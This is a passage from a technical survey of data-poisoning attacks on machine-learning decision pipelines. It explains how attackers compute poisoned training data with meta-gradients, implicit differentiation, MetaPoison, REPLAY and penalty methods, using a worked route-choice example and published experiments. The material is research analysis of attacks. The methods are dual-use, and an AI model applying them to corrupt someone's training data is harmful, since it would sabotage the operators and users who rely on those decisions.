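If training starts at the optimum, one training step captures 75% of the effect, two steps 94% and three steps 98%. With a single weight, stopping early does little harm, because the attacker can compensate for a gradient that is too small by taking a larger step. With many weights, stopping early can also turn the gradient in the wrong direction. At the same training step size, the effect along a direction where the loss has a curvature of 15 reaches 75% of its final value in one step. Where the curvature is 0.15, the effect reaches less than 1% in one step and only 53% after 100. Stopping early therefore leaves out most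 of the attack's effect on weights that training changes slowly.

More seriously, the derivative in the right-hand column, taken after one step from w = 0, has the wrong sign. An attacker who stopped there would raise the last feature, although lowering it makes B look more expensive. The sign is wrong because the first step is proportional to Σuᵢyᵢ, which grows with the feature. Raising the feature also lowers the slope through Σuᵢ², but this effect appears only in later steps.

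Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, analysed this behaviour for quadratic losses. They found that a large step size eventually makes the derivative converge quickly, but only after a phase in which its error may stay large for arbitrarily long. With a smaller step size, the error starts to fall at once, but more slowly. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis to other smooth training procedures, provided that every step brings the weights closer to the optimum by at least a factor ρ below 1. After k steps, the error in the derivative is at most

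ρᵏ · (initial error in the derivative) + k · ρᵏ⁻¹ · Γ · (initial distance of the weights from the optimum)

where Γ depends on how quickly the derivatives of the training step change with the weights. The first term always shrinks. In the second, k·ρᵏ⁻¹ can grow for a long time before it falls, with a peak after about 100 steps if ρ = 0.99. The second term vanishes if training starts at the optimum, so the left-hand column of the table shows no growth in the error. In the right-hand column ρ is 0.25, Γ is 0.2 and the initial distance is 2, and the bound equals the actual error at every step.

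As a remedy, Mehmood and colleagues suggest not differentiating through the early training steps. The attacker trains as usual but starts the recurrence only when the weights are near the optimum, which also saves memory. After six steps from w = 0, differentiating only the last three gives −0.261, compared with −0.264 for all six. Starting each training run from the previous run's weights has a similar effect.

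### The attack algorithm and its cost

Kinsey's algorithm combines the four factors as follows.

1. Choose random starting perturbations ε.
2. Train the predictor on the poisoned data from several random sets of starting weights, for T steps each, and update dwₜ/dε alongside the weights. Keep the run with the lowest training loss.
3. Predict θ̂ for the target, solve for the decision x\*, and compute dx\*/dθ̂ from the KKT system.
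4. Multiply the four factors and replace ε with ε − γ · dL_adv/dε, where γ is the attacker's step size.
5. Move any εᵢ outside its bounds back to the nearest allowed value. Return to step 2 until ε settles or the iterations run out.

Suppose the attacker wants the carrier to take route A and may change only the last feature. In the smoothed copy, the first two factors of the gradient multiply to −0.6, the third is the target's feature, 4.8, and the fourth is −4/15. The gradient is therefore 0.768, and because it is positive, the attacker lowers the feature. With γ = 0.1 and full training at each iteration, five iterations bring the feature from 4 to about 3.65. B's predicted cost is then 10.05, and the real pipeline switches to A. With a budget of only 0.3, the projection would stop the feature at 3.7, where B's predicted cost is 9.98 and the attack fails. An attacker who can change all four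 features needs to lower each by only 0.125.

Step 2 uses restarts because a neural network can reach different minima from different starting weights. By keeping the best run, the attacker approximates the w\* in the formulation. However, the operator may train only once, from other starting weights, and reach a different minimum where the poisoned data have less effect. The run the attacker keeps can also change from one iteration to the next, so the attack loss may not fall steadily.

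The attack trains the model for T steps in every iteration of every restart. With 100 iterations per restart, 5 restarts and T = 200, the attacker must run and differentiate 100,000 training steps. The algorithm updates dwₜ/dε during training, so it must also store one number for every pair of a weight and a data entry. For a network with 1,000 weights and 250 records of 10 features each, that is 2.5 million numbers to update at every step.

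Since L_adv is a single number, the attacker can avoid this table by working backwards. The backward pass starts with the vector a_T = dL_adv/dw_T, which combines the first three factors. At each step it adds −ηaₜMₜ₋₁ to the gradient, then computes aₜ₋₁ = aₜ(I − ηHₜ₋₁). In the two-route example, a_T is −2.88, and three steps from the optimum contribute 0.576, 0.144 and 0.036, which sum to 0.756, close to the exact 0.768. This method handles only one vector of 1,000 numbers at a time, but it needs the weights from every training step in reverse order. Storing 200 sets of 1,000 weights takes little memory, so memory is unlikely to limit an attack on a small pipeline.

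Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that storing the result of every operation would take terabytes even for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Storing only the weights and other optimiser state after each step takes much less, but still too much for a large model. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few of these states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the training run. It gives the exact derivative, and the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. In its simplest form, a run of 1,000 steps requires about 11 times the computation of ordinary training. Repeating the run exactly requires fixing every random choice in it, such as the order of the records. An attacker can fix these choices on a private copy but cannot know which ones the operator's training run will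 use.

Even an exact derivative can be useless for improving an attack. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite or unhelpful derivatives, because the outcome of training changed too abruptly with the data. They obtained usable derivatives by modifying the routine, for example by widening the network, scaling down its output and moving its normalisation layers. Poisoning data this way lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. Because they modified the training routine to suit the method, the result may not apply to an operator who uses a standard one.

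### Differentiating at the end of training

If training reaches an exact minimum, the attacker can ignore the steps that led there. The gradient of the training loss is zero at w\*, and it must remain zero when the data change slightly. Differentiating this condition gives H · dw\*/dε + M = 0, or

dw\*/dε = −H⁻¹M

Applying the same implicit differentiation to the training problem as to the decision gives −4/15 immediately in the example. For a linear predictor trained by least squares, this method is the better choice because it is exact and H has only as many rows as the model has weights.

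The attack is harder to compute for neural networks. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that the time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the memory with the square. For a million weights, H has a trillion entries. An attacker can avoid building H by solving Hv = dL_adv/dw for v and then computing the gradient as −vᵀM. An iterative solver needs only products of H with vectors, which the attacker can approximate from differences between training gradients. The method still requires H to be invertible and training to end very near a minimum, and a neural network with redundant weights often satisfies neither condition.

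Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, tested a version that solves both the training problem and the linear system approximately. Their attacker added bounded noise to 9,000 of 45,000 training images of handwritten digits, to lower the accuracy of a linear classifier with a strongly convex training loss. They compared six methods with equal computing budgets and tried 200 random settings for each. In their best settings, the three methods that took between 155 and 418 training steps per attack step reduced test accuracy to between 76.8% and 78.1%. The three that took only one training step left it between 83% and 90.9%. One of these took 85 steps on the linear system and still left test accuracy at 90.9%, so in that case solving the linear system more accurately did not make up for too little training.

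This experiment shows that too little training can weaken an attack even on a simple model. It does not involve an optimiser, but an attacker targeting a two-stage pipeline can use any of these methods to obtain dw\*/dε and then multiply by the other three factors as before. In decision-focused learning, the optimiser is part of the training loss, so computing H and M requires second derivatives through it.

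### Reversing or shortening the training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed back-gradient optimisation to attack neural networks without inverting H or storing the whole training run. Their method trains the network for a limited number of steps, between 60 and 200 in their experiments, then works backwards, reconstructing each earlier set of weights from the one after it and accumulating the gradient. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

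The method assumes that the attacker can retrace training exactly. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as feasible for gradient descent with a fixed step size, while Engstrom and colleagues say that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible. Undoing a step requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which are unknown, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the two-route example, the first step goes from w = 0 to w = 1.5, and undoing it with the gradient at 1.5 gives 1.125 instead of 0. A smaller step size would reduce this error. This example does have an exact inverse, but it multiplies any rounding error by four at each step back, or by almost 17 million over 12 steps.

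*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) differentiates through only two training steps. The attacker does not know the victim's starting weights or the order in which training uses the records, so the method uses 24 models at different stages of training. It simulates two training steps on each model, computes the resulting attack loss, and changes the poisoned images to lower the average loss across the models. Between changes, each model trains for one more pass through the data, and any model that finishes training restarts with new random weights. The attack makes 60 changes, which takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image.

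Huang and colleagues stop at two steps because numerical errors accumulate over a long chain of derivatives, and because poisoned data fitted to a single complete run work poorly on a network with other starting weights. The averaging is meant to find data that push the weights in a harmful direction at any stage of training. In the two-route example, looking two steps ahead from w = 0, 1.5 and 1.875 gives derivatives of −0.05, −0.2 and −0.2375. Their average has the correct sign but is only about 60% of the exact value. In one test, the attack targeted the fine-tuning of an image classifier already trained on clean data, and about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for it to succeed every time.

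The method relies on many small pushes adding up to the attacker's desired result over a full training run. This suits an attack meant to make a classifier give a particular label. It may suit an attack on a decision pipeline less well, because a push doesn't help the attacker until the prediction crosses a boundary, and pushing further than necessary makes the change easier to notice. Kinsey used this method only against the network that outputs decisions directly. Against the two-stage pipeline, Kinsey retrained one model from scratch at every attack iteration and differentiated through a longer part of its training.

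### Imitating a harmful gradient

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compute the attack one training step at a time. At each step, the attacker chooses the gradient that would do the most harm if sent to the model directly, then searches for training records that produce a similar gradient and adds them to the current batch. This method does not require differentiating through the training run.

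A record that produces the desired gradient may not exist. Each image in the experiments has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, so changing an image cannot produce most gradients. Even so, when poisoned images made up 1% of the data, three of four training runs with stochastic gradient descent diverged. Against Adam, a common training method that rescales gradients, the attack only slowed training and reduced accuracy moderately. With 20% poisoned data, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, depending on the type of attack.

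The attacker in these experiments knows the current weights and can add new records at every training step, a threat model that Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now. It does not fit a carrier that retrains overnight on a stored file well, because there the attacker has to choose all the changes before training begins and never sees the weights during training. A pipeline that updates its model continuously from public reports would come closer, although the attacker would still need access to the weights. The experiments also measured general damage to a classifier. To force a particular decision, the attacker would have to derive the harmful gradient from L_adv, which again requires the derivative of the optimiser's solution.

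## Why differentiating through end-to-end training is difficult

The meta-gradient recurrence uses H and M, the second derivatives of the training loss, at every step. In a two-stage pipeline, the loss is an explicit formula and both are routine to compute. In decision-focused learning, the gradient of the loss already contains the derivative of the optimiser's solution, so the attacker has to differentiate that derivative to compute H and M.

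### The derivative of a derivative

Let f be a utility, and let ℓ(θ̂) = −f(x\*(θ̂), θ) be the loss on one record. Write J for dx\*/dθ̂, which comes from the KKT system. The first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction are

∇ℓ = −Jᵀ∇ₓf

∇²ℓ = −Jᵀ(∇²ₓₓf)J − Σₖ (∂f/∂xₖ) · ∇²xₖ\*

where the sum runs over the components of the decision. Training needs only the first line. The meta-gradient also needs the second, and its last term contains the second derivative of the solver's solution. With squared error, ∇²ℓ is simply 2I, and no solver is involved.

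Kinsey writes the derivative of the solution with an explicit matrix inverse. In practice, as *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) explains, software solves one linear system per problem and never forms the full derivative. The second derivative needs two more solves with the same KKT matrix. One accounts for the effect of a change in the matrix on the first solution, and the other for the effect of the prediction on the decision and multipliers inside the matrix. For n records and T training steps, one run and its meta-gradient therefore require:

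| Operation | Two-stage | Decision-focused | Decision-focused, n = 250, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problems solved | 1 | nT + 1 | 50,001 |
| KKT matrices factorised | 1 | nT + 1 | 50,001 |
| Linear systems solved with them | 1 | 3nT + 1 | 150,001 |

With 100 attack iterations and 5 restarts in each, the attacker solves about 25 million decision problems, compared with 100 for the two-stage attack. Kinsey calls the computing requirements prohibitive, though they may not be for small problems. A portfolio of 50 stocks, with a lower limit on each and one budget constraint, gives a KKT matrix with 101 rows, which takes about a million operations to factorise. A single modern graphics processor could feasibly repeat that 25 million times, even if each solve needs several factorisations. But the number of operations needed to factorise a dense matrix grows with the cube of its number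 of rows.

Recent methods reduce the computation needed for the first derivative. Linghu, Liu and Deng (2026), in *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, let any solver find the decision, then replace the constraints with smooth penalties for the differentiation step. The linear system has one row per decision variable (50 in the portfolio example), and its solution converges to the exact derivative as the smoothing shrinks. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, avoid second derivatives of the decision problem. They add a small multiple of the training loss to the problem's objective, solve again, and infer the derivative from the change in the solution. Their guarantee holds only if the method correctly identifies the binding constraints. Both methods are for training, and neither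 paper tests them in an attack, where the attacker would have to differentiate the computed derivative again.

### What the second derivative misses

For the quadratic problems in Kinsey's synthetic experiments, the extra term turns out to be zero almost everywhere. Suppose the optimiser maximises θ̂ᵀx − ½xᵀQx subject to Ax ≤ b, with Q positive definite. Let B be the rows of A for the constraints that bind at the solution, assume that these rows are linearly independent, and let b_B be their limits. The KKT conditions reduce to

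Qx\* + Bᵀλ = θ̂ and Bx\* = b_B

The first equation gives x\* = Q⁻¹(θ̂ − Bᵀλ). Substituting this into the second gives λ = S⁻¹(BQ⁻¹θ̂ − b_B), where S = BQ⁻¹Bᵀ. Putting λ back into the first gives

x\* = Pθ̂ + r, where P = Q⁻¹ − Q⁻¹BᵀS⁻¹BQ⁻¹ and r = Q⁻¹BᵀS⁻¹b_B

Neither P nor r depends on θ̂, so as long as the same constraints bind, the decision is a linear function of the prediction plus a constant. When a constraint starts or stops binding, B changes and a different linear function applies. The solution is continuous and piecewise linear. Its first derivative jumps from one P to another, and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. This holds only for linear constraints. Kinsey's synthetic problem also limits the length of x, and if that means Euclidean length, the decision moves along a curved surface whenever the limit binds.

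If the true utility has the same quadratic form, the training gradient simplifies to P(θ̂ − θ). The least-squares gradient is 2(θ̂ − θ), so decision-focused training works like least squares with some components of the error removed. P removes every component that could only push the decision against a binding constraint. *You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) analyses the case where Q is the identity matrix. In a suitable basis, P is then diagonal, with a zero for each binding constraint and ones elsewhere. The paper also proves that, for convex problems in general, the gradient can be zero at a wrong decision because every improvement lies in the removed directions. At a corner with as many independent binding constraints as decision variables, P is zero. A record whose decision sits at such a corner contributes nothing to H or M, so changing that record appears to the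 attacker to have no effect.

The carrier's four records, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), show how misleading this can be. Suppose the carrier trains its model w·u on the true cost of its decisions, using the smoothed copy of the problem in which it can split the load. Route B's share is 1 while its predicted cost is below 8, falls by 0.25 per unit between 8 and 12, and is 0 above 12. Training starts at w = 2.5 and takes 100 steps of size 0.03. Only the last record's prediction, which starts at 10, is between 8 and 12. Each step lowers w by 0.015, and after 34 steps that prediction drops below 8. The gradient is then zero, so w stays at 1.99.

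On the sloping part the gradient does not depend on w, so H is zero and the meta-gradient just adds up 34 equal contributions. The result is 0.255 per unit of the last label and about −0.13 per unit of the last feature. Retraining gives very different answers:

| Change to the last record | Change in w according to the meta-gradient | Change in w after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Label raised from 8 to 9 | +0.255 | +0.0075 |
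| Feature lowered from 4 to 3.8 | +0.026 | +0.111 |

Raising the label halves the length of each step, but training then takes 67 steps instead of 34 and stops in almost the same place. The meta-gradient doesn't account for this because it holds the number of active steps fixed. It also underestimates the effect of the feature. Training stops when w times the last feature falls to about 8, so lowering the feature raises the value of w at which training stops. The derivative is exact for a tiny change that leaves the number of active steps at 34, but an attacker who can alter both entries and follows the derivative would use most of the budget on the label, which has almost no effect on where training stops. The smaller change to the feature raises B's predicted cost at u = 4.8 to about 10.08 and switches the route.

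In linear programmes even the first derivative of the solution is zero almost everywhere, so without smoothing both H and M vanish. Operators have remedies for this in training, but these do not necessarily help an attacker. The subgradient of the SPO+ loss, 2(x\*(c) − x\*(2ĉ − c)), is useful for training but constant between jumps. An attacker who alters the labels c therefore gets a meta-gradient of exactly zero, however long training runs. If the attacker alters the features instead, the meta-gradient captures only their direct effect on the prediction. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) describes another remedy, which compares the solution for the predicted costs with the solution for perturbed ones. If the perturbation is fixed, the difference between the two solutions is also constant between jumps.

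### Failures during a long training run

As Linghu and colleagues note, the KKT system becomes degenerate when a constraint binds with a multiplier of zero. Decision-focused training can end very close to such a point, because the gradient may vanish just as a constraint starts to bind. In the carrier's run, the final prediction is 7.96, where the multiplier on the constraint x_A ≥ 0 is only 0.04. One row of the KKT matrix is proportional to that multiplier, so the inverse contains entries of about 25, and a linear solve can magnify rounding errors by a similar factor. With a multiplier of 0.0001, the factor would be about 10,000.

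Software can avoid breaking down at these points. For one type of curved constraint, *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer* removes the singular direction before solving the system. Linghu and colleagues smooth the system, which keeps it well defined. But both methods return a single number for the response, even though the true response depends on whether the prediction rises or falls.

An attacker can also cause singularity on purpose. *Beyond NaN* (2022) constructs inputs that make the matrix of equality constraints singular, so that the optimisation layer's output is undefined. The proposed defence limits the matrix's condition number, which measures how close it is to being singular. The attack happens at test time and requires the input to affect the constraints, which are fixed in the poisoning attacks discussed here.

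Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the solver's limited precision adds an error e to the derivative at each training step. In the carrier's least-squares training, each step multiplied earlier errors by 0.25, so the total could never exceed 1.33e. If H is zero, as in the decision-focused run, earlier errors don't shrink, and 200 steps can add up to 200e. If the loss curves downwards, earlier errors grow. With a curvature of −1 and a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies them by 1.05, and the total after 200 steps can reach about 350,000e.

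The derivative can explode in the same way, even if every calculation is exact. If it grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, the influence of the first step is multiplied by about 17,000 after 200 steps. For a linear predictor and the quadratic problem above, this cannot happen within one piece unless the training step is too large, because the curvature is never negative. A neural network adds curvature that can be positive or negative. The meta-gradient can also vanish when most decisions sit at corners, because records there contribute nothing. Kinsey reports that exploding and vanishing gradients appeared frequently and were harder to counteract than in ordinary training.

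Even an accurate gradient may lead to a poor attack. If each decision has three linear pieces, as the carrier's does, 250 records can fall into up to 3²⁵⁰ combinations of pieces, though a model with few weights can reach only some of them. The attack loss may have a separate local optimum in many of these combinations, and the gradient in one gives no information about the others. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) shows that training itself can get stuck on a plateau, where the decision is wrong but the gradient is zero even after smoothing.

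Kinsey found that larger models had more optima of varying quality, and that the number also depended on the objective and constraints. Convex training does not remove this problem. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* notes that an early attack on support vector machines, which also differentiated KKT conditions, came with no certificate of optimality.

### Making the outcome of training smoother

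Engstrom and colleagues encountered a related problem in image classification. Their REPLAY algorithm computed exact meta-gradients, even for models with billions of weights, but with standard training routines these gradients were often useless because the outcome of training changed too abruptly with the data.

A training routine is called metasmooth if its outcome changes steadily with the data. Testing for this doesn't require computing a meta-gradient. The model is trained once on the original data, once after a small random change to the data, and once after twice that change. The test checks whether each weight moves in the same direction over both halves of the change. The score averages these checks, giving more influence to weights that moved further, and ranges from −1 to 1.

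Engstrom and colleagues used the score to choose changes to the training routine, and these changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The smoother the routine, the more an attacker could raise the validation loss by following the meta-gradient.

The poisoning test let the attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. At each attack step, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from random weights on shuffled data, then moved every pixel of the poisoned images in the direction given by the sign of its meta-gradient. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% on the metasmooth routine. When they put the same images into the training set of a standard routine, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker can therefore compute the poison on a private, smoother version of the training routine and still cause most of the accuracy loss when the operator uses the standard one.

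Engstrom and colleagues did not test a decision pipeline. REPLAY saves memory, which small pipelines hardly need, and it repeats parts of the training run, which would mean solving their decision problems again. The smoothing is more promising. In the carrier's example, suppose the slope of B's share in the attacker's copy changes gradually around a predicted cost of 8, following a logistic curve with a scale of 0.1. The same 100 training steps then give a meta-gradient of about 0.02 for the label and −0.48 for the feature, close to the effects measured by retraining. The curve gives the loss some curvature near the boundary, so H is no longer zero there, and the speed at which the weight arrived has less and less effect on the recurrence.

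To work on a real pipeline, the smoothing would have to be wide enough for training steps to land inside it. In the example, each step moves the last prediction by 0.06, so training would usually skip over a curve with a scale of 0.001. The smoothing would also have to be narrow enough for the poisoned data to work on the operator's unsmoothed training. The attacker's software would have to differentiate the solver's solution twice, while a library built for training needs to do so only once.

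The attacker could not tell from the metasmoothness score alone whether these conditions hold. If the attacker raises the carrier's last label by 0.5 and then by another 0.5, the unsmoothed routine raises w by 0.00375 each time. The score is therefore perfect, even though the meta-gradient is 34 times too large. The attacker would also have to compare the meta-gradient with the result of retraining on slightly altered data.

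### Penalty methods

Another approach avoids differentiating the training run. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, treat the data and the weights as variables of a single problem and penalise any weights at which training would not have stopped. Applied to a poisoning attack, the method minimises

L_adv(w) + (γ/2)‖∇_wL(w, ε)‖²

over both w and ε. It alternates between a few updates of the weights and one update of the data, and gradually increases γ. The weight update requires the product of H with one vector but never the inverse of H, and the method keeps only the current weights and data in memory. Mehra and Hamm prove that, under certain conditions, any limit point satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem in which the training gradient must be zero.

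On synthetic problems with ten variables, the penalty method found the solution with one weight update per data update, whereas a method that approximately solved the linear system needed at least ten. When H was singular, only the penalty method converged to the true solution. In a poisoning test, the attacker added one altered photograph to make a classifier of dogs and fish mislabel a chosen image. The penalty method needed smaller alterations than an earlier attack. Only the classifier's last layer was trained, which made the test much easier than an attack on a network whose layers are all trained.

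The penalty method is less suited to decision-focused learning. The training gradient still contains the derivative of each decision, so both updates need the second derivative of the solution and miss the same changes in the binding constraints. A zero gradient is also weak evidence that training would end at that point. In the carrier's smoothed problem, w = 13 gives every record a predicted cost above 12 for route B, so the model always chooses A and the gradient on the original data is zero. The penalty method could return this as a successful attack that changes no records, although training from w = 2.5 would never reach it. Mehra and Hamm recommend adding a multiple of the training loss in the early stages to avoid bad stationary points, but this would help only if the search started where the loss had a nonzero gradient.

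The attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) also targets decisions without computing the exact derivative. The attacker alters the recorded transitions from which a system learns a model of its environment, so that a policy trained in that model gets less reward in the real one. The exact derivative would require linear solves and computationally heavy second derivatives, so the attack uses BOME, a bilevel method that needs only first derivatives. The policy is itself a trained model, so the attack does not have to differentiate a constrained solver for every record.

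### Poisoning models that are constrained optimisation problems

Constraints can also apply to the trained model. For example, a model that predicts queues at a traffic light may have to satisfy limits on the minimum and maximum length of the green phase. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the poisoning of such transport models. The attacker knows the model and the training data, picks a target model, and changes the data step by step until training produces the target model.

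Wang and colleagues show why ordinary gradients fail with an example in which training on a single data value x produces ŷ = |x|. The attacker wants to maximise x + 2ŷ and starts at x = 0, where the derivative does not exist. Moving right gains 3 per unit and moving left gains 1, so the attacker should move right. They therefore use semi-derivatives, which measure the response to a change in one particular direction. They compute each by solving a small quadratic programme in which constraints with positive multipliers stay binding, while those with a multiplier of zero may become slack. In the carrier's smoothed problem, at a predicted cost of exactly 8, the semi-derivative would be −0.25 per unit for a rise in that cost and 0 for a fall.

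The paper proves that the attack's objective, the squared distance to the target model, shrinks by at least a constant factor at each iteration. The proof assumes that this distance is strongly convex in the data, which using a squared distance does not guarantee, although the paper says it does. In the carrier's least-squares training, changing the last feature to either 3.24 or 0.39 gives a slope of about 2.2, so the squared distance to that target has two separate minima, while a strongly convex function has only one. The convergence proof therefore covers fewer attacks than the paper suggests.

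The only experiment attacks a support vector machine that uses a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead to predict whether it will change lanes. The data are recorded trajectories from a US motorway. The clean model gave the two features weights of −7.64 and −13.34, and the attacker wanted the weights to be equal. The semi-derivative attack achieved this by slightly changing four records, while a gradient attack progressed more slowly and stalled after a few iterations. The experiment does not include an optimiser that acts on the model's predictions.

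Wang and colleagues assume that training has a unique solution and leave neural networks to future work. Decision-focused training often has no unique solution, even for a model with a single weight. In the carrier's smoothed problem, every slope up to 2 has the same training loss, so the data alone do not determine the trained model. Semi-derivatives would not fix the meta-gradient, because they also describe an infinitesimal change and do not capture the extra training steps that a larger change causes.

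An attacker can avoid all these difficulties by computing the poisoned data against a two-stage copy of the pipeline. Kinsey found that this often worked on decision-focused pipelines too, whereas direct attacks on them were unreliable.

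## Poisoning experiments on two-stage and end-to-end pipelines

*An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, from October 2022, appears to contain the only published experiments that poison both two-stage and decision-focused pipelines. The same four researchers had presented a preliminary study at a workshop that May. The workshop had no archival proceedings, according to its *Submission Information*, so the conference paper and Kinsey's dissertation are the main record of the results. In all the attacks, the attacker poisons data to lower the utility of the pipeline's decisions.

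### The learners and the attacks

Besides the two-stage and decision-focused pipelines, Kinsey attacked the simple joint model, a network that outputs the decision itself. It is trained to maximise the average utility of its decisions on the training records. Kinsey also tried training it to copy the best decision for each record, but this worked less well and overfitted more. Networks often struggle to learn an optimisation problem directly, so Kinsey used the model only as a substitute that needs little computation when computing poisoned data.

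Kinsey used a separate attack on each learner. For the simple joint model, Kinsey adapted MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues' method, which unrolls only two training steps. The attacks on the two pipelines used a meta-gradient computed over more steps. To test transfer, Kinsey trained both pipelines on data poisoned against the simple joint model, and decision-focused pipelines on data poisoned against two-stage ones.

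The attacker knew the model, the training data and the optimisation problem, and the pipelines had no defences. Every result is an average over five random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, the attack's starting point and, in the synthetic problems, the dataset.

### The three decision problems

In the synthetic problems, the optimiser maximises θ̂ᵀx − ½xᵀQx, the quadratic objective described earlier, with a diagonal Q, subject to a limit on the length of x and a varying number of random linear constraints. A small neural network predicts θ from normally distributed features, and the true θ is a function of those features plus a little noise. The training set has 250 or 750 records. Kinsey added constraints cumulatively, so a problem with nine constraints includes all seven from the corresponding seven-constraint problem.

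The portfolio problem uses daily prices of S&P 500 stocks between 2004 and 2017, limited to 50 stocks and 500 time steps. The optimiser chooses the share x of the money to put in each stock to maximise pᵀx − λxᵀQx, where p contains the expected returns, Q measures how closely the stocks move together, and λ sets the penalty for risk. For each stock, a network predicts the next return and a list of 32 numbers describing the stock. The entry in Q for two stocks is the cosine similarity between their lists. The true entry is the similarity of their returns over the next ten steps.

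The attacker changes the raw prices, because the pipeline computes its features from them. Raising one price by 1% raises the return for that step by about one percentage point and lowers the next return by about as much. A budget that is small relative to a price can therefore be large relative to a daily return. Changing one price also changes the return labels of two time steps, the similarity labels of 11, and every rolling average that includes the price. The general formulation, in contrast, leaves the labels unchanged.

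The matching problem uses Cora, a dataset of 2,708 scientific papers with 1,433 keyword features and the citations between them. Kinsey divided the papers into 27 groups, each with two sides of 50 papers. The pipeline predicts citations from the keywords and then matches papers on one side with papers on the other. Its decision is a 50-by-50 table of matching probabilities in which every row and column sums to 1. The objective has the same quadratic form as in the synthetic problems.

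With 2,500 decision variables, the KKT matrix has about 5,100 rows, compared with 101 for a portfolio of 50 stocks. Factorising a dense matrix of that size takes roughly 130,000 times as many operations. The keyword features are also binary, recording whether a paper contains each keyword. If the attacker shifts them by fractions, as the general formulation allows, checking for values other than 0 and 1 would reveal the poisoning.

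### Attacks through the simple joint model

MetaPoison did little damage to the simple joint model on the synthetic data. When Kinsey used the same poisoned data on the two-stage and decision-focused pipelines, their utility changed with no clear trend. In the portfolio and matching problems, the attack again had only a small effect on the simple joint model and no effect on the other two.

By contrast, Huang and colleagues' poisoned images worked reliably and transferred to other image classifiers. Kinsey concludes that methods from computer vision may not suit decision pipelines, where the tasks are different and the models much simpler.

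The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion, because the attack method and the target changed together. MetaPoison was used only against the simple joint model, and the attacks with a longer meta-gradient only against the other two. The weak results could come from looking only two steps ahead, or from a substitute model that learns the task badly and so has little in common with the real pipelines. Running MetaPoison against the two-stage pipeline, and the longer meta-gradient against the simple joint model, would help separate these explanations. Kinsey still considers an adapted MetaPoison promising for future work.

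### Attacks on the two-stage pipeline

Direct attacks on the two-stage pipeline were much more effective. On the synthetic data, they lowered its utility considerably more than the MetaPoison attacks did, and the same poisoned data also harmed the decision-focused pipeline. The attacks also transferred to the decision-focused pipeline in the matching problem. In the portfolio problem, transfer was often effective but inconsistent, which Kinsey attributes to the more complex objective and the conversion of prices into features.

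Researchers have long used substitutes in this way to attack other models that are hard to differentiate. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) notes that an attacker can target decision trees and random forests by computing a gradient-based attack against a differentiable substitute.

Whether such an attack transfers can depend on whether the attacker changes a feature or a label. In the carrier's two-route example, lowering the last feature from 4 to 3.65 makes the least-squares pipeline choose route A. With the decision-focused training described earlier, starting from w = 2.5, the same change leaves w at about 2.19. Route B's predicted cost at u = 4.8 is then about 10.5, so this pipeline also chooses A. Raising the last label by 0.63 also makes the least-squares pipeline choose A, but B remains the cheaper route in the altered record, so the decision-focused pipeline ends with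 w just below 2 and still chooses B.

The attacks on the synthetic and matching problems changed features, while those on portfolios changed both features and labels. This may partly explain why transfer was less consistent for portfolios, though Kinsey did not test the two kinds of change separately.

The number of constraints affected the strength of the attacks on synthetic data, but not in any simple way. This is plausible, because a new constraint may exclude a bad decision that the attacker could otherwise have caused, or a good one that the pipeline would otherwise have made. If the constraint is slack at both the clean and the poisoned decision, it changes neither. Kinsey warns that the lack of a simple pattern makes it hard to predict how well an attack will work on a new problem.

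### Direct attacks on the decision-focused pipeline

On the synthetic data, attacking the decision-focused pipeline directly sometimes worked well, but it was unreliable and took a lot of computation. Gradient descent often failed to find a good attack even in this simple setting, and the failures were more apparent when the attacker could change the data more freely. Kinsey also suspects that standard deep-learning software may not be numerically stable enough to compute the second derivatives. He concludes that the direct approach is probably not feasible against real-world models.

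The other two problems seem to point the other way. For portfolios, direct attacks on the decision-focused pipeline were on average more effective than attacks on the two-stage one, and in the matching problem the decision-focused pipeline also appeared more vulnerable. Kinsey thinks the likely reason is that it performed better before the attack. The utilities without an attack were:

| Problem | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
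|---|---|---|
| Portfolios | −0.65 to −0.32 | −0.094 to −0.005 |
| Matching | 2.37 to 2.90 | 2.65 to 4.59 |

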